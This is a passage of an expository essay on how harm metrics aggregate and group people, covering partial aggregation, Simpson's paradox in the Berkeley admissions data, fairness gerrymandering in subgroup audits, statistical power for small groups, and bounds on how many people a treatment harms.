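Francis asks how partial aggregation should treat people who will probably come to no harm. In the example, eight million New Yorkers face a one-in-ten-thousand chance of all dying together, and a hundred Texans are certain to die unless rescued. A rescuer can either remove the risk to the New Yorkers or save the Texans. Removing the risk saves 800 lives on average, but each New Yorker's expected harm is only 0.01 on the scale used above, compared with 100 for each Texan. If the rescuer uses expected harm to decide whose claims are relevant, the New Yorkers don't count at all.

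Francis argues against this by replacing the risk with a lottery that is certain to kill 800 of the eight million. Each New Yorker's risk is still one in ten thousand, but it would be very hard to justify letting 800 people die to save one known person. The New Yorkers' claims must therefore be relevant when weighed against a certain death. Francis adds that the relevance of one person's claim should not depend on whether others share their fate, so the same claims are also relevant in the original case, where either everyone in New York dies or nobody does.

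Francis proposes using two measures of harm. The harm a person might suffer if things go badly determines whether their claim remains relevant. Their expected harm determines how much the claim adds to the total, and whether it is strong enough to make other people's claims irrelevant. The New Yorkers' claims then count, and add up to 80,000 against the Texans' 10,000. A metric designer could copy this by applying a cut-off to the severity of the possible harm rather than the expected harm, so that small chances of death would stay in the sum.

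Under this proposal, trivial harms can outweigh a death if nobody knows who will die. A rescuer might have to choose between preventing the death of one Californian, who will be chosen at random, and preventing migraines in Texas. Each Californian's expected harm is too small to make the migraines irrelevant, so the rescuer should prevent the migraines if there are enough of them. Horton thinks it bizarre to allow this while denying that any number of migraines could outweigh the death of a known person.

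Francis answers with the example of in-flight entertainment. A rough calculation from the industry's share of the world economy suggests that air pollution from making these systems kills between 100 and 330 people a year, yet it is far from obvious that manufacturers should stop. If a leaking chemical were certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy, the case for stopping would seem much stronger. Many people feel this difference, but a rule that depends on it gives a company a reason not to find out who its victims will be.

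### What a penalty can express

Under partial aggregation, headaches count fully when nothing much worse is at stake and don't count when someone is dying. A fixed per-person penalty cannot reproduce this, because the weight of a headache depends on the other options. If the penalty for a headache is above zero, enough headaches will outweigh a death. If it is zero, the system will score causing a million headaches for no reason the same as causing none.

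Steuwer considers two ways to avoid this problem within a single total, and rejects both. The first treats each death as infinitely bad, but then two deaths are no worse than one. The second caps how much headaches can count in total, and does the same for each other kind of harm. Once a very large number of people already face a severe disability, one more hardly changes the total, so a rescuer might cure one extra headache instead of preventing one extra disability. Beckers and colleagues suggest treating the dying person as a group of one, whose disproportionate harm triggers the fixed penalty in their metric. That penalty can outweigh some number of headaches, but whatever its size, a large enough number will exceed it.

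These failures have a general explanation. *Aggregation with Constraints* (Rüger 2020) cites a proof by John Broome that a transitive ranking is additive if and only if it is separable. Separability roughly means that the value of what happens to some people does not depend on what happens to the rest. Partial aggregation gives up both separability and transitivity. A designer who wants it must therefore compare whole sets of options with each other and decide which decisions to judge together, since that choice can reverse the result.

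A designer who uses a plain sum avoids these difficulties but has to defend an exchange rate between trivial and serious harms. In the figures used here, 100,000 headaches are as bad as one death, and a different positive value for a headache would only change how many headaches equal a death. A designer who penalises only the largest individual harm needs no exchange rate but ignores the number of victims.

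## Which grouping gives the true picture

A metric that compares groups depends on how the analyst groups people. The same records can show a group doing worse than others when the analyst pools all the records, but better when the analyst splits the records into smaller categories. Critics of averages often recommend disaggregated evaluation, which can hide harm just as effectively as an average if the groups are poorly chosen.

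### How a comparison can reverse

Suppose an agency classes benefits claims as simple or complex and uses an AI system to decide them. An audit later counts how many valid claims the system rejected.

| Valid claims rejected | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80 of 800 (10%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| Complex | 100 of 200 (50%) | 360 of 800 (45%) |
| All | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 376 of 1,000 (37.6%) |

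Group b has the lower rate for both simple and complex claims, but its overall rate is more than twice as high. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference found in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are pooled. The statistician Edward Simpson described it in 1951, and Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had noticed similar effects around 1900.

The explanation is that each group's overall rate is a weighted average:

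overall rate = w1 × r1 + w2 × r2 + …

Here r1 is the group's rate in the first category and w1 is the share of the group's claims in that category. The formula gives 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18% for group a and 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 45% = 37.6% for group b. Most of group b's claims are complex, and the system often gets complex claims wrong for everyone.

If both groups had the same weights, no reversal could happen, because the overall gap would be an average of the gaps within categories, and an average of negative numbers is negative. For example, with half of each group's claims in each category, the overall rates would be 30% for group a and 26.5% for group b. A reversal therefore requires the groups to be spread differently across categories that have different rates.

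An analyst can divide the overall gap into a part due to different rates and a part due to different weights:

gap = sum of wb × (rb − ra) + sum of (wb − wa) × ra

Each sum runs over the categories, and a and b mark the groups. In the example, the difference in rates contributes −4.4 percentage points and the difference in weights contributes +24, for a total gap of 19.6 points. The paradox affects only rates and averages. A count, such as group b's 376 wrongful rejections, is the same however the analyst divides the claims.

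### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The best-known real example comes from the University of California, Berkeley. For the fall of 1973, its graduate programmes admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied but only 35% of the 4,321 women. With so many applicants, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. In 1975 three researchers at the university, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. W. O'Connell, looked for the departments responsible. They found that only four of the 85 departments showed a significant bias against women, while six showed a significant bias against men.

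The table gives the figures for the six largest departments.

| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| Total | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

The overall gap arises through the same mechanism as Simpson's paradox, although this is not strictly a case of it, because departments C and E admitted a smaller share of women than of men. About 51% of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted well over half of their applicants. Only 7% of the women did, and the rest applied to departments that admitted about a third of their applicants or fewer. The pattern extended across the university. XYZ Homework's *The cautionary tale of Simpson’s paradox*,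 part of an online textbook, plots each department's admission rate against the share of its applicants who were women. The fitted admission rate falls from about 57% in departments with hardly any female applicants to about 14% in those where women made up 80% of applicants.

An analyst can remove the effect of men and women applying to different departments by weighting the departments the same way for both sexes. The University of Pennsylvania's teaching handout *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* weights each department by its total number of applicants and gets admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. That looks like a bias in favour of women, but the size of the gap depends on the weights, and other weights are just as defensible.

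| Weights applied to the six departments | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Each sex's own applications | 45% | 30% |
| Everyone's applications, for both sexes | 39% | 43% |
| Men's applications, for both sexes | 45% | 51% |
| Women's applications, for both sexes | 30% | 30% |

The last row shows that if each department had admitted women at its rate for men, almost the same number of women would have got in. Most of the apparent advantage in the second row comes from department A, which admitted 82% of the few women who applied. Without that department, the rates would be about 33% for both sexes. Together, the six departments show no sign of rejecting women more readily than men, but whether they favoured women depends on how the departments are weighted. Bickel and colleagues pooled the results of all the departments using their own method and found a small but statistically significant bias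 in favour of women.

### Why the cause of the split matters

The arithmetic explains the 15-point gap, but it can't show whether anybody discriminated against women. That depends on why women applied to the departments they did.

In a study of two treatments for kidney stones, treatment A succeeded more often with small stones (93% against 87%) and with large ones (73% against 69%), but treatment B succeeded more often overall (83% against 78%). Doctors had mostly given A to patients with large stones, which are harder to treat. A patient should go by the results for each stone size and choose A, because stone size was fixed before treatment and affected both the doctor's choice and the result.

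Now suppose the same percentages described two drugs, and the categories were high and low blood pressure measured after patients took them. If the drugs work partly by changing blood pressure, splitting patients by blood pressure removes part of the drugs' effect from the comparison. The pooled figures are then the better guide, so the advice is reversed even though the numbers are the same. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a general test for this, the back-door criterion. Roughly, the split must account for every common cause of treatment and outcome, and the treatment must not affect the categories.

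An applicant's sex can affect the choice of department, so the Berkeley data resemble the blood-pressure case more than the kidney-stone case. The split figures show only whether departments treated their male and female applicants differently. The pooled figures show the combined result of every way sex may affect admission, including through the choice of department.

Several explanations for that choice fit the data. If women preferred subjects with few places, nobody may have wronged them, and the split figures give the fairer picture. If professors in department A discouraged women from applying, the department harmed women who never appear in its admission figures. If the university funded fewer places per applicant in subjects that were popular with women, the harm came from its budget, and comparing men with women within each department cannot reveal it. Bickel and colleagues blamed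 earlier stages of education, which they thought had steered women away from mathematics and towards crowded fields. In the World Economics Association's *Simpson's Paradox*, the economist Asad Zaman argues that different causal structures for the Berkeley figures lead to radically different conclusions.

Even answering the narrow question requires assuming that the men and women who apply to a department are about equally well qualified. Suppose that 90% of a department's female applicants are qualified but only 60% of the men are, perhaps because only the most confident women apply. The department admits two-thirds of the qualified women, 90% of the qualified men and nobody else. It then admits 60% of all the women and 54% of all the men, so it appears to favour women even though it discriminates against qualified women.

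The same issue arises with the benefits agency. If the law makes some claims complex, the agency can reasonably say that its system treats group b slightly better than group a. But if the system itself classes group b's claims as complex and demands extra documents for them, that classification is part of how the system harms group b, and the relevant comparison is 37.6% against 18%. An organisation can make almost any disparity disappear by splitting its figures by a category it controls, so an auditor should ask who assigned people to the categories before accepting them.

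Researchers face this problem in benchmark tests of racial discrimination, which might compare each racial group's share of police stops with its share of the population. In *Simpson's Paradox and Tests of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger agrees with earlier critics that the paradox undermines uncritical use of such tests, but argues that those critics misunderstood the paradox and that a causal analysis avoids their mistakes.

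### Reversal, thin spreading and cancellation

A headline figure can also hide a thinly spread harm without any reversal between levels. In case A of the payment system, the figures for each person, the group and the population are all losses, but the harm looks small per head. Splitting the group further would never turn the loss into a gain or uncover anyone who had lost more than 2 pounds. Adding up the losses reveals the harm, but it would not explain a reversal in rates.

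Cancellation happens when one group's gain offsets another's loss. Suppose a policy gives 3 pounds to each of 500,000 people and takes 3 pounds from each of another 500,000. The average change is zero, so a metric based on average welfare misses the loss to half the population. A metric that counts each person's harm separately sets gains to zero and gives a total harm of 1.5 million pounds.

Comparing the direction of each subgroup's change with that of the total distinguishes cancellation from Simpson's paradox. If the weights stay the same, the pooled change is an average of the subgroup changes, so it must lie between the smallest and the largest of them. Under cancellation, therefore, at least one subgroup moves in the same direction as the total, unless the total does not move. In Simpson's paradox, every subgroup moves in the opposite direction from the total, which is possible only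 if the weights differ.

### A pooled improvement that hid a decline

This check helps interpret a recent experiment on language models. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) asked whether training a model against gender bias affects how it handles other attributes, such as religion or disability. They used BBQ, a published set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one question, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to say who is a good preschool teacher. The ambiguous version gives no evidence about either teacher, so the correct answer is "not answerable". The clear version adds details that settle the question. Half the questions on each attribute are ambiguous and half are clear.

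Paraschou and colleagues trained three small models from 2023 and 2024 on 3,847 of the gender questions. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give a preferred answer and less likely to give a rejected one. They compared each model's accuracy before and after training on questions about the other attributes and on 961 gender questions they had left out of the training.

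With both types of question pooled, accuracy rose for every attribute in every model, by an average of 14.52 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 7.56 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.69 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But the results for physical appearance look very different when split by question type.

| Change in accuracy on physical appearance (percentage points) | Ambiguous | Clear | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.02 | +25.13 | +6.45 |
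| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.34 | +20.25 | +2.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.41 | +8.75 | +3.18 |

All three falls on ambiguous questions were statistically significant. Llama's accuracy on these questions also fell by 5.63 points for sexual orientation and 3.98 points for disability.

The table shows cancellation, although Paraschou and colleagues connect these results to Simpson's paradox. The models did worse on one half of the questions and better on the other, and each pooled figure lies between the two changes. For Qwen, the average of −2.41 and +8.75 is 3.17, almost exactly the pooled rise. Each half's share of the scored answers hardly changed. It shifted slightly for Mistral because Paraschou and colleagues scored only answers in the required format, and before training Mistral gave more unusable answers to the clear questions than to the ambiguous ones.

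The decline appears only when the analyst splits the results by both question type and attribute. Splitting by question type alone would have hidden it because, averaged over all the attributes, accuracy on ambiguous questions rose by about 3 points in each model.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that averages can hide a decline than it does about what caused the decline or whether it was harmful. A wrong answer to an ambiguous question means the model named someone without evidence, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether it chose the person who fits the stereotype. The experiment also had no comparison models trained on unrelated multiple-choice questions. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate what the models learned about gender from what they learned about the format.

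Some of the printed figures for Qwen must be wrong too. One p-value is 1.611, but a p-value cannot exceed 1. For questions about transgender people, the pooled gain of 1.97 points is smaller than both the gain on ambiguous questions (13.66) and the gain on clear ones (3.24), which is impossible when each type makes up half of the total. The figures for physical appearance pass this test.

Earlier work on simpler systems suggests something similar. Paraschou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chen and others in which methods that made a system fairer on one attribute made it less fair on another in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in up to 88.3% for some methods.

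### Fair to each group, unfair where groups overlap

An audit that examines one attribute at a time can completely miss harm to groups defined by two. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. A classifier (a system that sorts people into categories) accepts every black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else.

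| Share accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A system can accept black and white applicants at equal rates, and men and women at equal rates, while rejecting every black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can happen unintentionally, because training a system to equalise a few averages does not prevent unfairness that leaves those averages equal.

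Statistics about geographic areas can also change when somebody redraws the boundaries, even though nothing has happened to the people who live there. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Suppose four neighbourhoods of equal population form a square, and every resident of the two northern ones loses £10 while nobody in the south loses anything. Comparing north with south shows average losses of £10 and zero, but comparing east with west shows an average loss of £5 on each side and no disparity.

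Kearns and colleagues propose replacing the short list of groups with a very large collection of overlapping ones, defined by combinations of protected attributes such as race, sex and age. For every group g in the collection, they require

(share of the population in g) × |overall acceptance rate − acceptance rate in g| ≤ γ

where γ (gamma) is the largest violation the auditor will tolerate. In the example, each race and each sex scores 0.5 × 0 = 0. Black women score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so any limit below 0.125 exposes the classifier. The same approach works for error rates, such as the share of people that a system wrongly flags as a risk.

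The collection cannot include every possible group. Any system that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of exactly the people it got wrong, so an auditor who could define groups after seeing the results would always find a violation. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the collection to groups that a fairly simple rule can describe using only the protected attributes, such as women over 60. This excludes groups defined by their outcomes, such as the twenty people who lost 10,000 pounds.

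Even with that limit, eighteen yes-or-no attributes allow more than 260,000 combinations, so the auditor has to find the worst-treated group without checking each one. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to the known machine learning problem of predicting the system's decisions from the protected attributes better than chance. If a rule about race, sex and age helps predict who gets accepted, the people it picks out have an unusual acceptance rate, and the auditor has found a group to investigate. Under standard assumptions, no method can solve this problem quickly in every case, but ordinary techniques such as regression often find good answers in practice.

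The search can also help train a fairer system through a game between two programs. A "Learner" chooses a classifier that makes few errors, and an "Auditor" looks for the group the classifier treats worst. The Learner adds a penalty for that group to its objective and chooses again, and the process repeats for thousands of rounds.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested the method on four datasets, about crime in American communities, law students, school students and adult incomes, to see whether gerrymandering arises in practice when nobody designs it. In three datasets, classifiers trained for parity on single attributes treated subgroups much less equally than classifiers trained by the game. In the law-school data, parity on single attributes protected subgroups nearly as well. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial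 Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls such violations pervasive, which seems a little strong given this exception.

Treating subgroups more equally made the classifier less accurate. In the crime data, the method cut the worst violation from 0.026 to below 0.005, but the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. In Kearns and colleagues' illustration, a violation of 0.026 could mean a gap of 26 percentage points in false alarms for a group that makes up 10% of the population, and 0.005 would mean a gap of 5 points. Whether that improvement justifies four more errors in every hundred decisions depends on what the decisions are for. The records in this dataset describe whole communities, so the "groups" are sets of places with a similar racial make-up. Kearns and colleagues measured fairness on the same data they used for training, so results on new data could be worse.

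Subgroup auditing can also miss severe harm to small groups, because its formula multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population. Kearns and colleagues include this factor because estimates for very small groups are unreliable. But a group that makes up 0.1% of the population cannot score above 0.001, even if the system rejects every member. The twenty victims in case B are 0.002% of the population, so they would have almost no effect on the audit's result even if they all shared a protected attribute. The method is good at finding fairly large groups that broad categories conceal, but it gives little protection against harm concentrated on a few people.

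### When equal performance is a bad sign

Even an auditor who has chosen sensible groups can misread the results. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, argue that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness, even when the data represent each group accurately and the model fits the data as well as possible.

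The reason is again a difference in weights. Suppose a medical model can correctly diagnose 95% of patients with clear test results and 60% of patients with unclear ones, and that no model could do better with the same information. These rates are the same in two groups of patients, but 80% of group a has clear results and only 50% of group b does. The model's accuracy is then

group a: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%

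group b: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

The model treats patients with the same kind of result identically, yet the groups still differ by 10.5 points. A model that was right about 77.5% of patients in both groups would pass a test of equal performance, but only by levelling down, misdiagnosing 105 more people in every 1,000 in group a than the current model does.

Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out when to expect such gaps. In the example, the groups differ in their mix of patients, but a given test result means the same thing in both. In other settings, the same result means a higher risk in one group, perhaps because of an unmeasured cause. A model that doesn't use group membership as an input will then give inaccurate risk estimates for both groups, and adding that input should improve its predictions. They examine six such settings, and the best possible model is guaranteed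 to satisfy equalised odds (equal error rates among people with the same true outcome) in only one. In that setting, the disease is more common in one group but affects patients in the same way in both, and the guarantee holds only if the model doesn't use group membership.

They recommend adding an adjusted comparison to the ordinary one:

adjusted gap = the group's performance − the whole population's performance, reweighted to match the group's mix

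If the two groups of patients are the same size, 65% of the population has clear results and the model's overall accuracy is 82.75%. Reweighting the population so that only half has clear results lowers accuracy to 77.5%. This equals group b's accuracy, so the adjusted gap is zero and the mix of patients explains the whole difference. The Berkeley calculation that applied women's pattern of applications to both sexes worked much the same way.

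Pfohl and colleagues tried this on American census survey data, using models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Adjusting for people's recorded characteristics explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance. Adding race or ethnicity to the insurance model improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the same characteristics were related to insurance coverage differently in different groups. Nobody knows the causal structure behind these data, so the results can only narrow the possible explanations.

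The adjustment can also hide the harm a bad model does. Suppose the developer of the medical model collected too few examples of unclear test results, so the model is right about only 50% of those patients instead of the 60% it could have achieved. Accuracy falls to 86% in group a and 72.5% in group b. This hurts group b more, but the adjusted gap is still zero because the model is equally bad at unclear results in both groups. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. An auditor can partly address it by checking whether a better model is possible.

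Data that leave people out pose a harder problem. If doctors diagnose a disease less often in one group, the model may match the medical records very well and still miss many sick people in that group. Neither the ordinary comparison nor the adjusted one is then valid unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about who is missing and why.

A gap can also be harmful even when it has an explanation. Group b may have more unclear test results because its clinics have older equipment, which would put its patients at a real disadvantage even if the model did not create it. The model may have harmed nobody compared with having no model, but group b still gets 105 fewer correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients than group a. Adjusting for test results would remove that loss from the figures.

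## What can be detected at each level

Even a well-chosen grouping is useful only if the data can show what happened to each group. Detecting a harm spread thinly across many people may require a study of tens of thousands, and no matter how large a study is, it may not show how many individuals an action made worse off.

### Small effects need large samples

Suppose an app makes its users slightly unhappier, lowering their average score on a wellbeing questionnaire by 0.02 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary between people.) Nobody could see this in a single user. If a researcher picked one user and one non-user at random, the user would have the lower score about 50.6% of the time, barely more than chance.

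Averages over many people are much steadier. Take a trial that randomly gives the app to n people and withholds it from another n. The difference between the two averages has a typical chance error, called the standard error, of √(2/n) standard deviations. By convention, researchers report an effect at the 5% level only if the difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone produces a difference that large just 5% of the time. They usually also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. An estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 20% of the time, so the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off:

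effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.8² / effect²

Detecting an effect of 0.02 requires 2 × 7.84 / 0.0004, or 39,200 people per arm. Halving the effect quadruples the number. Testing one person repeatedly instead, with one reading a day, would take more than 200 years if that person's daily scores varied as much as scores vary between people.

A large sample reduces chance error but not bias. If the unhappiest users were slightly more likely to drop out of the trial, that alone could hide a difference of 0.02, even with millions of participants.

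The same formula gives the smallest effect that this trial could detect in part of its sample.

| Group's share of the sample | People per arm | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39,200 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 3,920 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 392 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 39 | 0.63 |

A trial large enough to detect the average loss can therefore miss much larger losses in small groups. If the members of a group making up 1% of the trial each lost 0.1 standard deviations, five times the average, the trial would detect this only about 29% of the time. The most likely finding would be "no significant effect in this group", which many readers would find reassuring.

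Pooling everyone is an even worse way to find harm confined to one group. If the same 1% lost 0.1 and nobody else lost any, the overall average would fall by only 0.001, and detecting that would take 15.7 million people per arm. Testing the group separately would take 1,568 of its members per arm, which a general sample of 156,800 per arm would contain. But splitting the data makes evenly spread harm harder to detect. Confirming an even loss of 0.02 within the 1% group takes 39,200 of its members per arm, or a general sample of 3.92 million per arm.

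### Many groups, few people

Researchers seldom know in advance which group to test, and testing all of them produces false alarms. With 100 independent tests at the 5% significance level, an app that harmed nobody would still appear to affect about five groups, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be over 99%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests, a result must be about 3.48 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, and the smallest effect the trial can reliably detect in a 1% group rises moderately, from 0.20 to 0.31. A bigger problem is that more detailed groups soon have few or no members. The eighteen yes-or-no attributes in Kearns and colleagues' audits define more than 260,000 combinations, but this trial has only 78,400 participants.

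Significant estimates from small groups also tend to be too large. Even without a correction, the measured difference for a 1% group must be at least 0.14 to count as significant. If the group's true loss is 0.02, any significant estimate of that loss is at least seven times the true value.

Statisticians often deal with this by borrowing data from other groups, a method called partial pooling. It replaces each group's result with a weighted average:

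estimate = w × the group's own result + (1 − w) × the overall average

w = variance of true effects between groups / (that variance + the squared standard error of the group's result)

Suppose true effects vary between groups with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a 1% group shows a loss of 0.20. Its standard error is 0.071, so w is about 0.33 and the combined estimate of its loss is 0.33 × 0.20 + 0.67 × 0.02, or about 0.08. If the assumption about variation is right, the typical error falls from 0.071 to 0.041. A better version uses data mainly from similar groups. The US Census Bureau estimates child poverty in small counties by combining survey results with predictions based on tax and food-assistance records.

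Partial pooling reduces errors across all groups but underestimates harm in exceptional ones. If this group's true loss were 0.20, the method would on average report less than half of it. An auditor looking for badly harmed groups should therefore publish the group's own result, with its margin of error, beside the pooled estimate.

### Why averages cannot show how many people were harmed

Larger samples reduce chance error, but they don't show how many individuals a treatment made worse off. That would require comparing each person's outcomes with and without the treatment at the same moment, and only one of the two can be observed.

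Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out what we can still learn from the data when the outcome is yes or no. Suppose 50% of people do well untreated and 60% do well treated. The share of people the treatment helps is then 10 percentage points larger than the share it harms, but several combinations of the two shares give that difference. The table shows the two extremes for 100 people.

| How a person would fare | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
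|---|---|---|
| Well either way | 50 | 10 |
| Well only if treated | 10 | 50 |
| Well only if untreated (harmed) | 0 | 40 |
| Badly either way | 40 | 0 |

In both columns, 60 people do well with treatment and 50 without, so no trial of this treatment, however large, can tell them apart. If p0 is the share who do well untreated and p1 the share who do well treated, the general limits are

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

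The upper limit holds because anyone harmed would do well without treatment and badly with it. Kallus proves that these limits are the tightest possible without further information, and that the exact share harmed can be known only in degenerate cases, where people's recorded characteristics perfectly predict the outcome under one of the options.

Less complete information about people can still narrow the range. Suppose the population consists of two equal groups. Treatment raises the share who do well from 20% to 70% in one group and lowers it from 80% to 50% in the other, so the overall share still rises from 50% to 60%. The share harmed is between 0 and 20% in the first group and between 30% and 50% in the second, which averages to between 15% and 35% of the population. Disaggregated evaluation therefore shows that the treatment harms at least 15% of people, although it helps on average.

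Kallus calculated a lower limit on the share of people a policy change would harm, using data from an experiment on unemployed people in France. Some had counselling from a public service and some from private firms. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would slightly raise the share in work within six months. Based on the averages alone, the lower limit was zero, so it was possible that nobody would lose from the change. Once Kallus took account of people's characteristics, the limit rose above zero, even allowing for sampling error. Some people must therefore lose, but nobody can identify them individually from the data.

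When a harm has an observable baseline, we can identify the people it affected. In case B of the payment system, the accounts show who lost 10,000 pounds because we know what the balances would otherwise have been. Nobody has a comparable record of how an unemployed person would have fared with a different counsellor.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Two treatments with the same survival rate can differ greatly in the harm they cause. In an example from Richens and colleagues, both treatments raise survival from 50% to 80%, but Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

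Survival rates alone do not distinguish the treatments, and Kallus's limits on the share of patients harmed are 0 to 20% for both. A more exact answer requires knowing how the treatments work. Treatment 1 never kills, so it harms nobody compared with no treatment. For Treatment 2, Richens and colleagues get 10% because they assume that half of the patients it kills would have recovered untreated. The figure would be 0 if the treatment killed only patients who would have died anyway, and 20% if it killed only patients who would have recovered. An autopsy might show that the drug caused a death, but not that the patient would otherwise have lived.

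Beckers and colleagues find harm of 16% and 20% by changing the baseline and the test of causation. They use being cured as the baseline, compare each treatment with every available alternative, and assume that the effects of the options are independent. Of the 20 patients in every 100 who die under Treatment 1, Treatment 2 would have cured 16 (80%). The other four would have died whatever the doctor did, so Treatment 1 did not harm them.

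Treatment 2 kills 20 patients, 10 of whom would otherwise have died of the disease. Richens and colleagues use a "but-for" test, which asks whether the patient would have lived without the treatment, so they count only the other 10 deaths. Beckers and colleagues count all 20 because they use a broader definition, under which a cause that pre-empts another still counts, just as someone who shoots a dying man causes his death.

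Making one change at a time shows what each change contributes. The middle row keeps the but-for test and uses Beckers and colleagues' baseline and alternatives.

| Who counts as harmed, per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Those who die but would have lived untreated (Richens and colleagues) | 0 | 10 |
| Those who die but would have lived under some alternative | 16 | 16 |
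| Those whose death the treatment caused, including by pre-empting the disease (Beckers and colleagues) | 16 | 20 |

Treatment 1 would have saved 16 of the 20 patients whom Treatment 2 kills, so the treatments tie in the middle row. The new baseline and alternatives account for all of Treatment 1's 16% harm, and the broader view of causation adds the last four percentage points for Treatment 2. By the same reasoning, a doctor who treated nobody would harm 46 patients in 100, because 92% of the 50 who died would have recovered with at least one of the treatments. Under Richens and colleagues' baseline, that harm is zero.

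A patient deciding whether to see the doctor at all needs the first row, but judging the doctor's choice of treatment requires comparing it with the available alternatives.

### Whether decisions should rest on unobservable harm

Since no trial can observe these harms directly, researchers in precision medicine, which tailors treatment to individual patients, disagree about whether doctors should consider them. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) argues that doctors should ask how the individual patient would respond with and without treatment. The paper tries to infer this by combining randomised trials with records of patients who chose whether to be treated. If some people die in a trial but nobody who has a choice dies, then patients' choices must be related to how they respond.

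Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". They rework one of Mueller and Pearl's examples, in which 49% of men in a trial recover with a drug and 21% without it. Among 100 men who choose freely, 70 take the drug, of whom 49 recover, and 30 refuse it, of whom 21 recover. By the trial's rates, treating all 100 would also produce 49 recoveries, so the men who refuse the drug would never recover if treated. Treating none would produce 21 recoveries, which the men who refuse the drug already account for, so the men who take it would never recover without it.

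| Men | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| 70 who want the drug | 49 | 0 |
| 30 who refuse it | 0 | 21 |
| All 100 | 49 | 21 |

The combined data show that treatment benefits exactly 49% and harms 21%. Suppose a doctor who doesn't know what a patient wants gives harm three times the weight of benefit, in the spirit of "first, do no harm". Three times 21 is 63, which exceeds 49, so the doctor treats nobody, and 21 men in 100 recover instead of 49. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical. They would treat whenever the drug raises the chance of recovery, given what the doctor knows about the patient, because that rule produces the most recoveries.

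This is a strong objection to giving harm a large extra weight, but the example also shows why the combined data are worth having. A doctor who asked each man his preference and followed it would achieve 70 recoveries. Dawid and Senn agree that it is better to learn the patient's preference than to estimate harm without it. They also doubt that real data would support such exact conclusions, which require the men in the trial to be similar to the men choosing freely. In one arthritis study, even two nearly identical sub-studies had patients who differed in important ways.

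Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish counterfactual from interventionist harm. A treatment causes counterfactual harm when a patient's outcome is worse than it would have been otherwise, and interventionist harm when it gives patients with known characteristics worse expected results. Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither approach, but warn that if policymakers optimise for the counterfactual kind, "in general, more people will die". Patients would also almost never learn whether they had been harmed in the counterfactual sense, so nobody could check such a policy directly against its results.

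Mueller and Pearl objected to the idea that a rational decision-maker could ignore counterfactuals. In reply, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that the two analyses always agree about whether there is harm, and that people on both sides will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. That still leaves cases like the drug for men, in which extra weight on harm reverses the decision. Beckers and colleagues describe both positions with a single rule:

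treat if the probability of benefit > (1 + λ) × the probability of harm

At λ = 0, this is Dawid and Senn's rule, because benefit minus harm equals the average effect. In the example, the decision changes once λ exceeds about 1.33.

A smaller weight may sacrifice little average benefit. Treatments 1 and 2 both save 80% of patients, so preferring Treatment 1 causes no extra deaths. Richens and colleagues also modelled doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole and found that a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the average benefit. Many patients would accept that trade if the estimate of harm is right, but it depends on assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which the trial data cannot confirm.

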